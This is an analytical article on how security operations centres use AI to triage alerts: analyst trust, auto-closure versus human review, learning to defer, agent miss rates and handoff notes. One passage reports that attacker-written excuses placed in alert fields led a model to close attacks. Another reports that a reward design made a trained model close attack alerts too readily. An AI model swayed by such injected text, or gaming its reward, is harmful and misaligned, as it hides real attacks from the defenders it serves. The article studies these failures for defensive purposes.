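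The participants also had good reason to stick to their own answers, because the advice was right only about half the time, making it no more useful than a coin toss. They didn't clearly object to AI in particular, since they switched answers about as often when the advice supposedly came from a human. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's first answer.

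Analysts in a SOC may reject an AI's verdict because they know something it doesn't. At NCSA, anyone who knew about the undocumented test scanner should have rejected a malicious verdict on it. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* describes a 2015 experiment in which knowing the particular network improved accuracy more than general expertise did. Analysts start to under-use the AI when they conclude from an error like the one on the scanner that it is also wrong about alerts where local knowledge makes no difference.

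One memorable error could also lead analysts to ignore useful AI output. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* reports that two-thirds of the 536 people in SANS's 2026 AI survey had been misled by AI guidance in the past year, 9% of them more than twenty times. Some caution is justified, since 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. The survey does not show whether one bad experience outweighs a long run of correct verdicts.

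Fear of blame may also matter. An analyst who closes a real attack on the AI's recommendation will have to explain that decision, while a needless escalation takes some of a colleague's time. The same fear could make analysts refuse a correct proposal to disconnect a server, because they would have caused any resulting outage. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged harmful actions more severely than equally harmful inaction. That research did not test this effect in SOCs, so applying it to them is an inference.

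### Running the AI without acting on it

A SOC can find out how much to trust an AI tool by first running it on live alerts without acting on its verdicts. The system stores the verdicts but hides them from analysts, who work as before. The SOC then compares the verdicts with the analysts' dispositions. A senior analyst re-examines the disagreements, because the original analyst may have been wrong, and a sample of the agreements, because the AI and the analyst may have made the same error. This measures the tool's accuracy on the SOC's own alerts before analysts get used to accepting or dismissing its output.

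Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports that 57% of 534 security leaders polled by Strike48, a security company, said AI agents must prove accurate in their own environment over time before they would trust them to act autonomously. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, told Help Net Security that practitioners can learn to run a system in parallel for long enough to see where it goes wrong. Both are opinions, and neither shows that a trial period makes analysts less likely to ignore useful AI output.

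In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, compared with 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public responded almost identically to both descriptions. This suggests indirectly that evidence of testing may persuade people who have learned to look for it. But the figures count every change of answer, including cases where people gave up a right answer because the adviser was wrong.

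A trial can measure false alarms fairly quickly, but measuring missed attacks takes much longer. NCSA's attack alerts came from only three attacks in 578 days, so a three-month trial there could easily have contained none. An AI that caught all of ten independent attacks could still have a miss rate as high as 26%, because a tool with that miss rate would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Replaying recorded attacks would supply more cases.

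### Error rates, editing and a narrow first task

After a SOC measures the errors, it can publish them by alert type. Suppose an AI handles 800 phishing alerts with 10 errors and 200 login alerts with 40 errors. Its overall error rate is 5%, but it is wrong on about 1% of phishing alerts and 20% of login alerts. Analysts who know only the average will probably check too many phishing alerts and too few login alerts. The SOC should also separate wrong benign verdicts from wrong malicious ones, since their consequences differ.

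The older alarm studies partly support this remedy, because people who were told how reliable an alarm was adjusted how often they responded to it. The studies don't show that people picked the right alarms to respond to. Published rates can direct attention to the riskier alert types, but Microsoft's trial suggests they don't help analysts find the mistakes within each type.

Analysts should also be able to edit the AI's output. If they can only accept or reject a report, one false line in an otherwise sound investigation forces them to reject all of it or approve an error. There is little evidence for this remedy. Participants in the Dropzone study liked keeping control of the investigation, according to Help Net Security, but the study did not compare editable reports with fixed ones. The analysts Tilbury and Flowerday surveyed might not want to edit drafts, since they had little desire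 for that kind of shared work.

That preference does fit with giving the AI a small task to complete alone, such as collecting a user's recent logins. The analyst then receives finished work instead of sharing every decision with the AI. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually, and Bromiley says practitioners are more comfortable letting AI classify threats than letting it confirm that an attack is real. A good first task is therefore well defined and frequent, with a result that an analyst can check in seconds.

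Strike48's co-founder, Tim Leehealy, also recommends narrow jobs, but told Infosecurity Magazine that distrust is highest in teams with only one use for agents. He attributes this to teams giving a single agent a broad instruction to act like a junior analyst. Another explanation may be that teams which distrust their first agent don't add a second. The poll can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show whether starting narrowly builds trust.

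### Why raising trust in general would backfire

If a manager told analysts who reject good verdicts to trust the AI more, they would also accept more bad verdicts, because they don't know in advance which ones are good.

Suppose the AI judges 10,000 alerts benign and is wrong about 10 of them, which are attacks. An analyst reviews them all, rejecting 10% of the correct verdicts and 60% of the wrong ones. That means 999 needless investigations and six attacks caught. In the terms of signal detection theory, the analyst's sensitivity is:

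d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) ≈ 1.5

After a campaign to build trust, the analyst rejects only 3% of the correct verdicts, and needless investigations fall to about 300. If the campaign has changed only the analyst's criterion and left sensitivity at 1.5, the analyst rejects about 36% of the wrong verdicts and catches between three and four attacks. The SOC avoids about 700 needless investigations but misses two or three more attacks. Its records would show only the drop in investigations, because nobody knows about the missed attacks.

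The analyst would need a d′ of about 2.1 to reject only 3% of correct verdicts and still catch six attacks. Reaching that level requires better evidence about each alert (such as whether a script carries its vendor's digital signature), which confidence in the AI can't replace.

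## Choosing which alerts a person reviews

Most alerts are harmless, so most of an AI's verdicts are benign. A SOC has four main options for handling those verdicts:

- **Auto-closure:** the SOC closes the alert on the AI's verdict, and nobody looks at it.
- **Labeled review:** an analyst checks the alert with the AI's verdict on the screen.
- **Blind review:** an analyst judges the alert without seeing the verdict, and the SOC compares the two afterwards.
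- **Blind sampling:** the SOC closes most of the alerts automatically and sends a random few to blind review.

### Microsoft's case for auto-closure

Microsoft's phishing agent automatically closes emails it judges benign, so analysts see only those it judges malicious. Based on the trial, Bono argues that having people review the closed emails would have little benefit, because analysts who see a benign verdict will probably agree with it.

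But the same results also support keeping the reviewers. Analysts who saw no verdicts caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly called benign, while those who saw the verdicts caught 54%. If seeing the verdict is what makes reviewers less useful, a SOC could keep the reviewers and hide the verdict, for all alerts or for a sample. Even reviewers who saw the verdicts caught more than half of the attacks that auto-closure would have missed.

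Bono also argues that auto-closure does not reduce protection. Based on the trial's figures, auto-closure with an agent that finds 80% of attacks would catch 70% of attacks overall, compared with 79% in the control group. Adjusting for analysts' experience shrinks the gap to four percentage points, which is not statistically significant. But Bono set out to test whether the catch rate stays within about three points of manual review, and the published figures are compatible with a drop of around 15 points.

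### A week of reported emails

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails in a week and 120 of them are malicious, close to the 12% in Bono's random sample. The AI has a precision of 0.80 (80% of its malicious verdicts are right) and a recall of 0.80 (it flags 80% of the attacks). Bono says these figures are close to Microsoft's internal measurements. The AI labels 120 emails malicious, of which 96 are attacks, and labels 880 benign, of which 24 are attacks.

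The table applies the trial's rates to the 880 benign verdicts.

| Option | Attacks caught (of 24) | False alarms | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-closure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labeled review | 13 | 120 | 26 |
| Blind review | 20 | 300 | 35 |
| Blind review of a random 10% | 2 | 30 | 3.5 |

The labeled-review row uses the rates of the analysts who saw the verdicts. They caught 54% of these attacks, raised false alarms on 14% of harmless emails and took 1.8 minutes per email. The blind rows use the control group's figures of 83%, 35% and 2.4 minutes. The hours are based on reading Bono's times as minutes, although they are labeled as seconds.

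Under either option, analysts must also handle the 120 malicious verdicts, which takes about six hours and catches about 84 of the week's 120 attacks. Adding blind review raises the totals to about 104 attacks and 41 hours. Auto-closure therefore catches about four-fifths as many attacks in about a seventh of the time, which is a better argument for it than the claim that reviewers would only have agreed with the AI.

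Both catch rates would probably be lower in practice, because attacks would be rarer. One in 37 of these emails is an attack, compared with one in 20 for the trial's analysts who saw benign verdicts and one in five for its control group. The trial's blind group would be a better guide to blind review, but Bono did not publish its catch rates.

Blind sampling lets the SOC estimate how many attacks auto-closure is missing, though the sampling itself catches very few. A single week's sample of 88 emails would contain only two or three attacks, too few for a reliable estimate.

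### When a review is worth its cost

The choice between closing an alert and reviewing it depends on six quantities:

- p = the chance that the alert is an attack, given everything known about it, including the AI's verdict
- r = the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is an attack
- f = the chance that the reviewer raises a false alarm if it is harmless
- M = the loss from a missed attack
- R = the cost of the review
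- A = the cost of a false alarm

If the SOC closes the alert, its expected loss is p × M. If an analyst reviews it, the SOC pays for the review, still loses M when the analyst misses an attack, and sometimes pays for a false alarm:

expected cost of review = R + p × (1 − r) × M + (1 − p) × f × A

Review is the better choice when it costs less than closing. After rearrangement, the rule is to review when:

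p × r × M > R + (1 − p) × f × A

The left side is the expected savings from the review. It includes r because a review saves nothing if the reviewer doesn't recognize the attack.

In the email example, suppose each false alarm takes another 15 minutes of work. Labeled review of the 880 emails then takes 56 hours (26 for the reviews and 30 for the false alarms) and catches 13 attacks, so it is justified if catching an attack is worth more than about 4.3 hours of analyst time. Blind review takes 54 hours more than labeled review and catches seven more attacks, so the extra time is justified if catching an attack is worth more than about 7.7 hours.

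A phishing email that leads someone to give away a password could easily cost more than that, but M is an average that also covers emails nobody fell for. The person who reported the email had at least noticed something odd, although colleagues may have received the same message.

Reviewing benign verdicts is much harder to justify when attacks are very rare. At the base rate measured at NCSA, an AI that is right on 99% of both malicious and benign alerts would be wrong in one of every 989,902 benign verdicts. With the review times and error rates from the trial, labeled review of those alerts would be worthwhile only if the harm from a missed attack were equivalent to about 119,000 hours of work, or roughly 60 years for one person, so auto-closure is the only realistic choice for most of them.

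A SOC should apply the review rule separately to each type of alert and machine, because relying on an average across all of them can lead it to skip alerts that deserve review. Alerts from one detection rule may be much more likely to indicate an attack than alerts from another, and a missed attack on the server that manages everyone's passwords does far more damage than one on a test laptop.

### When analysts' hours run out

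The rule can recommend more reviews than the analysts have time for. In that case, the SOC should rank alerts by the net benefit of each minute spent on them:

[p × r × M − (1 − p) × f × A] ÷ R

Analysts then work down the list until their time runs out. Ranking alerts by the expected loss prevented per minute of review can put a less suspicious alert first. Suppose a missed attack results in a loss of 20 hours and reviewers catch 80% of attacks, and leave false alarms aside. A server alert with a 5% chance of being an attack takes 30 minutes to review, so each minute of review prevents 1.6 minutes of expected loss. An email with a 2% chance takes five minutes, so each minute prevents 3.8 minutes of expected loss, and the analyst should review the email first.

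Sending an alert for review also causes more delay when analysts are busy, because it holds up the others in the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for this with a method that penalizes both expert reviews and the time cases spend waiting. A SOC that followed this approach would send more of its doubtful alerts to people on a quiet night than during an incident. An attacker could exploit this by setting off harmless alerts to fill the queue, so alerts about the most important machines should probably go to a person however long the queue is.

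Teams also have to decide who reviews each alert. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) studies this in fraud detection, where one model flags suspicious cases and a second system distributes them among reviewers with limited workloads. The system accounts for the different costs of missed fraud and false alarms.

### Learning to defer

An alert that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for an analyst, so the simple method of sending people the alerts on which the AI is least certain does not always help. Suppose the AI is right about 70% of the time on alerts about encrypted traffic, and analysts with the same logs are right 60% of the time. Sending analysts these alerts would take up their time and make the decisions worse.

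Learning to defer is a machine-learning method that takes the person's ability into account. *FiFAR* (2023) credits the idea to Madras and colleagues, who argued that deferring on the model's uncertainty alone is not the best policy because it ignores how well the human performs. The system trains a classifier, which judges the case, and a deferral rule, which decides whether to use that judgment or ask a person. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of such systems, gives the quantity that training tries to minimize. In simplified form, it is:

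total loss = AI's losses on the cases it keeps + human's losses on the cases it defers

Some versions also limit the total amount of human review. The result is close to the review rule above, except that the system uses past cases to learn where the AI and the analysts tend to be wrong, so nobody has to estimate each chance by hand.

The human's losses in this formula come from decisions people made on the cases. If analysts made those decisions without seeing an AI verdict, the results will not apply to reviews where the verdict is shown. In Microsoft's trial, the control group missed 17% of the attacks that the AI had wrongly labeled benign, while reviewers who saw the label missed 46%. A system trained on the control group's decisions would underestimate how many of these attacks reviewers miss when they see the label, and would defer too many alerts to them.

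A second problem is missing data. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), which also deals with fraud, points out that learning to defer needs a human decision on every training case. Once the system is running, people decide only the cases it defers. The other cases have no human decision and differ from the deferred ones, so developers can't simply retrain the system on its own records. Blind sampling would help because it supplies human decisions on a random set of alerts that the AI would otherwise have closed.

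Analysts also get tired. Most versions of the method assume that a person's reliability is constant, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026). The paper's version adjusts what it defers based on the expert's recent performance. That would be hard to copy in a SOC, where nobody may discover for months, if ever, that an analyst closed an alert about a real attack.

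Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, adapted the method to SOCs. Their system, called L2DHF (learning to defer with human feedback), keeps adjusting its deferral rule after deployment. It handles an alert as follows:

1. A classifier gives the alert a priority, such as critical, high or low.
2. The system looks for a matching alert in a store of those that analysts have already checked. If it finds one, it uses the analyst's priority.
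3. If there is no match, a second model either accepts the classifier's priority or defers the alert to an analyst.
4. The analyst confirms or changes the priority. The answer goes into the store and also serves as feedback that trains the second model.

Jalalvand and colleagues tested L2DHF on two public datasets of network attacks. They report that its accuracy on critical alerts was 13–16% higher than that of the comparison systems on one dataset and 60–67% higher on the other. It also deferred 37% fewer alerts on the first dataset.

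These results are weak evidence about real analysts because the tests used public datasets rather than a working SOC. Feedback that is always right would make deferral look better than it is. In live use, the store would apply any analyst's mistake to every matching alert.

### How often AI closes real attacks

The case for auto-closure depends on how many alerts about real attacks the AI closes. Sophos, which monitors other organizations' networks, has used auto-closure on live alerts. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports that the company's system processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months, closed 61% of them and had a false negative rate of 1.36%. The system scores each alert based on how analysts recently handled similar ones, such as those about the same user or the same kind of attack, and closes the alert if the score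 is low enough.

That rate probably differs from the share of attacks missed, because Turcotte and colleagues trained the system to predict whether an analyst would open an investigation. If analysts routinely dismissed some type of attack, the system would learn to dismiss it too, and comparing its predictions with their decisions would not reveal the error.

Even 1.36% can mean a lot of alerts. Analysts investigated 13.5% of the alerts in the training data. If that share also held for the live alerts, the system closed about 5,700 alerts that analysts would have investigated. Closing many of these would have had little effect, because an investigation contained about five alerts on average and the other alerts could still have prompted it.

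Agents built on language models have done much worse in some tests. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common types of agent on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. Each agent started each investigation with only the alert and had to search the recorded logs for evidence. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best agent wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst wrongly closed 70.2%.

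The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. One agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but only 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Four of the five agents also found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though nobody may look at a closed alert again. Asking an agent to review its own work didn't help. One agent corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones into errors.

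Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which needs stronger evidence to close an alert. It must find positive signs of harmless activity or search thoroughly enough to justify closing the alert. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision, a second challenges the proposal without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts (7 of 225). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the five earlier agents, but nearly all the alerts it sent were attacks.

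The debate between agents doesn't seem to have reduced the misses. All 31 proposals that the deciding agent overturned were to escalate harmless alerts. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system. A more likely explanation is how the first agent searches, since it is designed to treat an empty result as a gap in the evidence. AIDA averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

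The set of alerts was also unusually easy to sort. Two web-server detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts, two fewer than AIDA, with no false alarms, though the agents had no way of knowing in advance that the rules would separate the alerts so well. Those 220 alerts came from an attacker looking for weak points. Of the five from other stages of the attack, AIDA missed four. It missed only one of the 20 attack alerts in a second set of 337 alerts, but both sets come from the same family of recorded attacks.

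*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested language models in a simulation of a large technology company. In one test, 59 alerts contained evidence of an attack. Google's Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31 of them, and the larger Gemini 4 closed 21. Because one attack can set off several alerts, Canale also counted the attacks for which analysts had no open alert left. There were 17 of these out of 39 attacks with flash-lite and 12 with Gemini 4. But false alarms also fell, from about 33 a day to about three.

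An attacker can also write text that makes a model more likely to close an alert. Canale had another model write text for fields that an attacker controls, such as the path of a program, and try again whenever it failed. Within eight attempts, flash-lite closed 56% of the attacks that it had not closed without the added text. The most effective text was a plausible excuse, such as a claim that an internal team had authorized a debugging tool for an urgent fix.

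Training can make a model too willing to close alerts. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a harmless alert and 0 for sending it to review. For an attack, the reward was −1 for closing and 0.5 for review. If p is the chance of an attack, the expected rewards are:

closing: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

review: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.5 = 0.5p

Closing has the higher reward whenever p is below 0.4, so the model is rewarded for closing an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, which few SOCs would accept. On types of attack it had not seen in training, the model closed 36% of attack alerts before this stage of training and 43–86% after it, depending on the run. Canale suggests that the reward caused the change but could not test this directly.

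Canale limits in advance which alerts the model may close. Alerts with a high risk score, and those showing rare signs of serious trouble, go straight to analysts. The model can close the others only if it reports at least 90% confidence. In three simulations, the earlier detection stages found 127 attacks, of which 102 reached analysts regardless of the model. Gemini 4 assessed the other 25 and hid none of them, while false alarms fell from about 18 to 6 a day. In three new simulations, however, it hid four attacks.

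The confidence limit works only if the model's verdicts are more accurate when its confidence is higher. Canale's small models output 90% confidence for every answer, so the limit never stopped them from closing any alerts. The probability that the model assigns to its verdict, checked against known cases, might provide a better measure, but Canale did not test that.

The share of attack alerts closed in these tests ranged from about 1% to 86%, depending on the tool, the alerts and the definition of a miss. A SOC that uses auto-closure therefore has to measure the rate on its own alerts, for example by blind sampling.

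### A model in which more review catches fewer attacks

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, reach the surprising conclusion that reviewing every alert can make a SOC worse at detecting attacks. In their mathematical model, detection falls from 0.971 when analysts review 12% of alerts to 0.885 when they review all of them. The formula is:

detection = D × [v × h + (1 − v)]

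D is the chance that the AI-assisted tools flag an attack (0.984), v is the share of flagged alerts that analysts review, and h is the chance that an analyst recognizes an attack (0.90). When analysts review every flagged alert, v is 1 and the chance of detecting an attack is 0.984 × 0.90 = 0.885.

The last term, (1 − v), produces the result because it assumes that the system acts on every flagged alert nobody reviews and that the action always works. Analysts can only approve an action that would have happened anyway or stop it by mistake, so any imperfect analyst lowers detection. If the SOC closed unreviewed alerts instead, that term would disappear, and detection would rise from 0.106 at 12% review to 0.885 at full review. The SOC does close alerts with benign verdicts if nobody reviews them, so the model gives no reason to avoid reviewing those alerts.

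Even where the assumption holds, analysts prevent many wrong actions. Aljumaily and colleagues assume that 2% of cases are attacks. At that rate, having analysts review all of 10,000 cases instead of 12% of them would miss about 17 more attacks but prevent more than 1,100 additional actions against harmless activity.

They also conclude that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all, but their formulas don't show this. Detection and false alarms both change linearly as review increases, so for any fixed value placed on each, the best choice is to review either none of the alerts or all of them.

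The model assumes that analysts are right equally often however many alerts they review, and that they pick alerts at random. Neither is likely in a real SOC, and fatigue could make it best to review only some of the alerts, a result the formulas don't allow. Suppose the SOC closes unreviewed alerts, and an analyst's catch rate falls steadily from 90% when reviewing very few alerts to 30% when reviewing all of them. The analyst would then catch the most attacks by reviewing about three-quarters of the alerts, catching 34% of the flagged attacks compared with 30% when reviewing everything.

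## What the AI should hand over with an alert

An analyst who reviews an alert needs enough information to notice when the AI is wrong. Microsoft's phishing agent supplies a verdict and a plain-language explanation, but analysts in Bono's trial still missed nearly half of the attacks wrongly labeled benign. A structured note whose parts an analyst can check one at a time might work better.

### The handoff note, field by field

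The note proposed here has eight fields, each meant to prevent a particular mistake by the reviewer. None of the experiments described below tested all eight together.

| Field | What it contains | Reviewer error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The verdict and, in one sentence, what happened on which machine or account | Approving a verdict without knowing what it covers |
| Supporting records | The log entries behind each part of the claim, with links to the originals | Accepting a fact that the AI misread or invented |
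| Evidence against | The records that fit the claim worst | Ending the review once the explanation sounds complete |
| Empty searches | Each search that returned nothing, with the machines, hours and data it covered | Taking an empty result as proof that the activity is harmless |
| Unavailable sources | Logs and tools that the AI could not reach | Assuming that the AI checked everything |
| Leading alternative | The most likely other explanation, and the record that would settle the matter | Anchoring on the AI's explanation |
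| Confidence | The AI's stated confidence, and how often similar verdicts proved right | Trusting or doubting every verdict equally |
| Decision and deadline | What the analyst has to decide, by when, and what happens if nobody answers | Rushing a decision that can wait, or delaying one that can't |

Each link should open the exact record. In the earlier example of the fake backup script, the analyst had only a general link to the logs and had to search for the result of the signature check. With a direct link, the analyst could have read the result in seconds.

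Ordinary software should use the system's activity log to list the searches the AI ran and the sources that were unavailable, because a language model can misreport what it did. Software can also confirm that every cited record exists and contains the quoted value. The analyst still has to judge whether the record supports the claim.

If the AI has to fill in the field for contrary evidence every time, it will produce trivial objections, and analysts will learn to skip them. It should be able to enter "none found" if it lists the records it examined. Attackers can write text that ends up in the evidence, so the note should mark any quoted text that came from outside the organization.

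To keep the note quick to check, the claim, the strongest evidence against it and the decision should be visible at once, with the rest one click away. (Whether the analyst should see the verdict before the evidence is a question for the design of the review step.)

### No evidence found, and evidence of absence

"No malicious activity found" can mean that the AI looked in the right place and the traces of an attack were missing. It can also mean that the AI looked somewhere an attack would have left no traces. How much an empty search should reassure the analyst depends on how likely it was to find something if there had been an attack:

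odds of an attack afterwards = odds before × (chance of an empty result if it is an attack ÷ chance of an empty result if it is harmless)

Suppose an alert has a 20% chance of being an attack (odds of 0.25), and the search never finds anything when the activity is harmless.

- If the search finds traces of 95% of attacks, an empty result multiplies the odds by 0.05. The chance of an attack falls from 20% to about 1%, so this is evidence of absence.
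- If the search finds traces of only 10% of attacks, an empty result multiplies the odds by 0.9. The chance falls to about 18%, so the AI has found no evidence but has ruled out very little.
- If the log was unavailable, there was no search, and the chance is still 20%.

A one-line explanation could describe all three in the same words. AIDA, by Tsegai and colleagues, addresses this problem with a stricter rule for closing alerts. A SOC can estimate how often a search finds traces by running it on recorded attacks. Without that estimate, the note should at least give any known reason why the search could have missed an attack.

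### The 3CX alerts

The same distinction mattered in the attack on 3CX, a company that makes software for phone calls over the internet. In March 2023, 3CX unknowingly sent customers updates that contained malware. According to Huntress (2023), a security company, the malicious updates first appeared on March 22, and the industry learned of the attack on March 29, when another company, CrowdStrike, published a warning.

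TechTarget reports that a SentinelOne security product had already blocked the 3CX app for about a week and that customers had asked about it on 3CX's forum. The moderators appeared to treat the problem as SentinelOne's mistake and told customers to contact SentinelOne.

In an interview for CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, 3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, confirmed that the company had seen an alert and not taken it very seriously, because its app often set off such warnings. Staff uploaded the app to VirusTotal, a site that scans files with many antivirus engines. No engine flagged it, and Galea said "we just left it at that". In Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), an extract from a report in The Register, he denied that 3CX had ignored the alerts and said a second check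 a few days later had given the same result. 3CX's own incident update starts its account on March 29, with reports from a third party.

The clean scan was a case of no evidence found. Antivirus engines can easily miss malware that is new to them, and running the same check again added little. Three other facts could also have reassured a reviewer wrongly:

- The app had a valid digital signature from 3CX. NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, an advisory from the Irish government's cybersecurity center, describes the infected version as digitally signed. A missing signature can expose a fake, as with the backup script, but a valid one shows only who signed the file.
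- Apple had checked the Mac version for malware and found none, as the security researcher Patrick Wardle pointed out.
- The malware waited seven days before it contacted the attackers' servers. During that week, a search of the network logs for those servers would have come back empty on an infected machine too.

A handoff note on this alert would have listed the VirusTotal scan among the searches that found nothing, with a warning that the scan may miss new malware. The leading alternative to a false alarm would have been that someone had tampered with 3CX's software before its release. Comparing the flagged files with those in the previous version could have tested that.

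The note might not have changed the outcome. Galea's company was judging an alert about its own product, which is different from a SOC reviewing an AI's verdict. Its first reaction was also understandable if most of the earlier warnings were false alarms.

### What Google's summaries left out

An AI can lose important details even when an investigator has written them down. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 18 of Google's security analysts and 50 of its closed incidents. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced, summarized each incident from its ticket notes. Fifteen of the analysts then compared these summaries with the ones colleagues had written at the time.

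Analysts preferred the human summary to the AI's in 61% of 211 comparisons. They found factual errors in the AI's summary in 42% of comparisons, and criticized the facts in the human summary in 4%. In 35%, they said the AI's summary lacked important details. About four analysts judged each incident, so these percentages are shares of comparisons, not of summaries.

The AI's summaries had strengths too. In 41% of comparisons, analysts credited them with relevant details, many of which the human summary lacked. Analysts praised their readability 29 times and complained about it five times.

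Some of the errors would matter a great deal in a handoff. One summary left out that investigators had found no evidence of anyone using an exposed key. Another implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, although its first stage had run. A third said a ticket was closed because no action was needed, when investigators had closed it because they lacked supporting data, so an inconclusive case was presented as a harmless one.

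Google probably caused some of the omissions by asking the model for two or three sentences that a junior colleague could follow, without technical words. A note with fixed fields would make many omissions easier to notice, because the reviewer would see an empty field. Invented facts need a different remedy, which is a link to the record.

In a second experiment, analysts edited 75 of the AI's drafts. They corrected at least one fact in 59% of the drafts, yet found editing easier than writing a summary from scratch for 48% of them and harder for 17%. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but that difference could be due to chance.

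Two other analysts later compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons. This is limited evidence for AI drafts because the analysts who wrote the originals were working on live incidents and may have been in a hurry. A fairer test would have compared the edited drafts with the 67 summaries that participants wrote from scratch during the experiment. The evaluation also didn't measure how many factual errors remained after editing.

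The analysts most feared that the AI would insert a false fact and nobody would notice. Several also complained about the effort of checking every statement. One said that writing a summary makes an analyst step back and confirm that the investigation answered its original questions, a habit that automation could remove. Kramer and colleagues add that tired reviewers may let errors through. Of the 13 who answered the final survey, seven preferred to work from AI drafts and five preferred to write alone.

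### Four explanation formats

The form of an explanation may affect accuracy as well. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four formats on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each format, and classified them as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. The formats were:

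- a confidence display, with probability bars and colors
- a written rationale of two or three sentences
- a counterfactual, which shows what would have changed the AI's recommendation (for example, that an alert would have had lower priority if its source address had not been on a list of known threats)
- a layered hybrid, with a confidence bar on view and a written rationale that the participant could open

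| Format | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Layered hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The hybrid had the highest accuracy, though its lead over counterfactuals was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals took the most time and effort. Participants spent about seven seconds per alert inspecting them, partly because they could move sliders to see how the AI's recommendation would change.

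These results are weaker than they look. Each format was tested with 24 people judging four alerts, so each accuracy percentage is based on 96 judgments, and the hybrid's lead over written rationales amounts to about 11 more correct judgments. Rajhans reports that several of the differences in accuracy are highly significant, but a simple calculation that treats all judgments as independent supports only the largest one, between the hybrid and the confidence display. Comparing each participant's own results across formats can make a test more sensitive, but participants would have had to respond very uniformly to produce results as strong as those reported.

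The AI was also simulated, with recommendations generated from a fixed template. Rajhans does not report how often they were wrong or how participants did on the wrong ones, and no group saw recommendations without explanations. The study therefore can't show whether any format helps people catch the AI's mistakes. The hybrid format also scored highest on "trust calibration", but that score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so trusting a wrong recommendation would raise it too.

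Rajhans found that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically. The paper still recommends written rationales as the main format for junior analysts, with counterfactuals as a follow-up. Since junior analysts do most of the triage, a SOC should be wary of that advice.

Counterfactuals are useful in a handoff note because they point to a fact the analyst can check. If the verdict depends on an address being on a threat list, the analyst can look at the list. A language model may be wrong about what would change its verdict, but software can test its claim by running the model again without the threat-list record.

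### When a good explanation makes things worse

An explanation helps an analyst catch errors only if it tends to look different when the verdict is wrong. A language model can write a fluent defense of either verdict. An explanation that would read equally well whether the verdict was right or wrong should not make the analyst more confident, but people tend to take a clear and complete account as a sign that someone has investigated properly.

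Recent experiments fit this account but don't prove it. Novices in Rajhans's study over-trusted fluent rationales, and participants in Tariq and colleagues' study similarly trusted a confident chatbot. At Google, the AI's summaries won praise for readability but had many more factual errors than the human-written ones, so readability was a poor guide to accuracy.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of persuasive writing on wrong verdicts. That would take a trial in which everyone sees the same wrong verdicts, some with a persuasive explanation, some with a plain list of records and some with no explanation. Microsoft's trial did not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the verdicts.

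### Checking the confidence figure

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. About 95% of the verdicts the AI gives with 95% confidence should be correct. In the hypothetical table below, a SOC has checked 1,000 benign verdicts on doubtful alerts.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts checked | Correct | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 485 | 97% |
| 95% | 300 | 261 | 87% |
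| 80% | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The AI is overconfident at every level. At 95% stated confidence, 13% of its benign verdicts are wrong, though an analyst would expect 5%. The SOC could correct the displayed figure by fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. The note should also give the number of checked cases, since a percentage based on ten verdicts is imprecise. Even with 300 cases, the true accuracy in the middle row could be from about 83% to 91%.

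Calibration alone doesn't make a tool useful. At NCSA's base rate, a tool that labeled every alert "benign, 99.99% confidence" would be perfectly calibrated and would never identify an attack.

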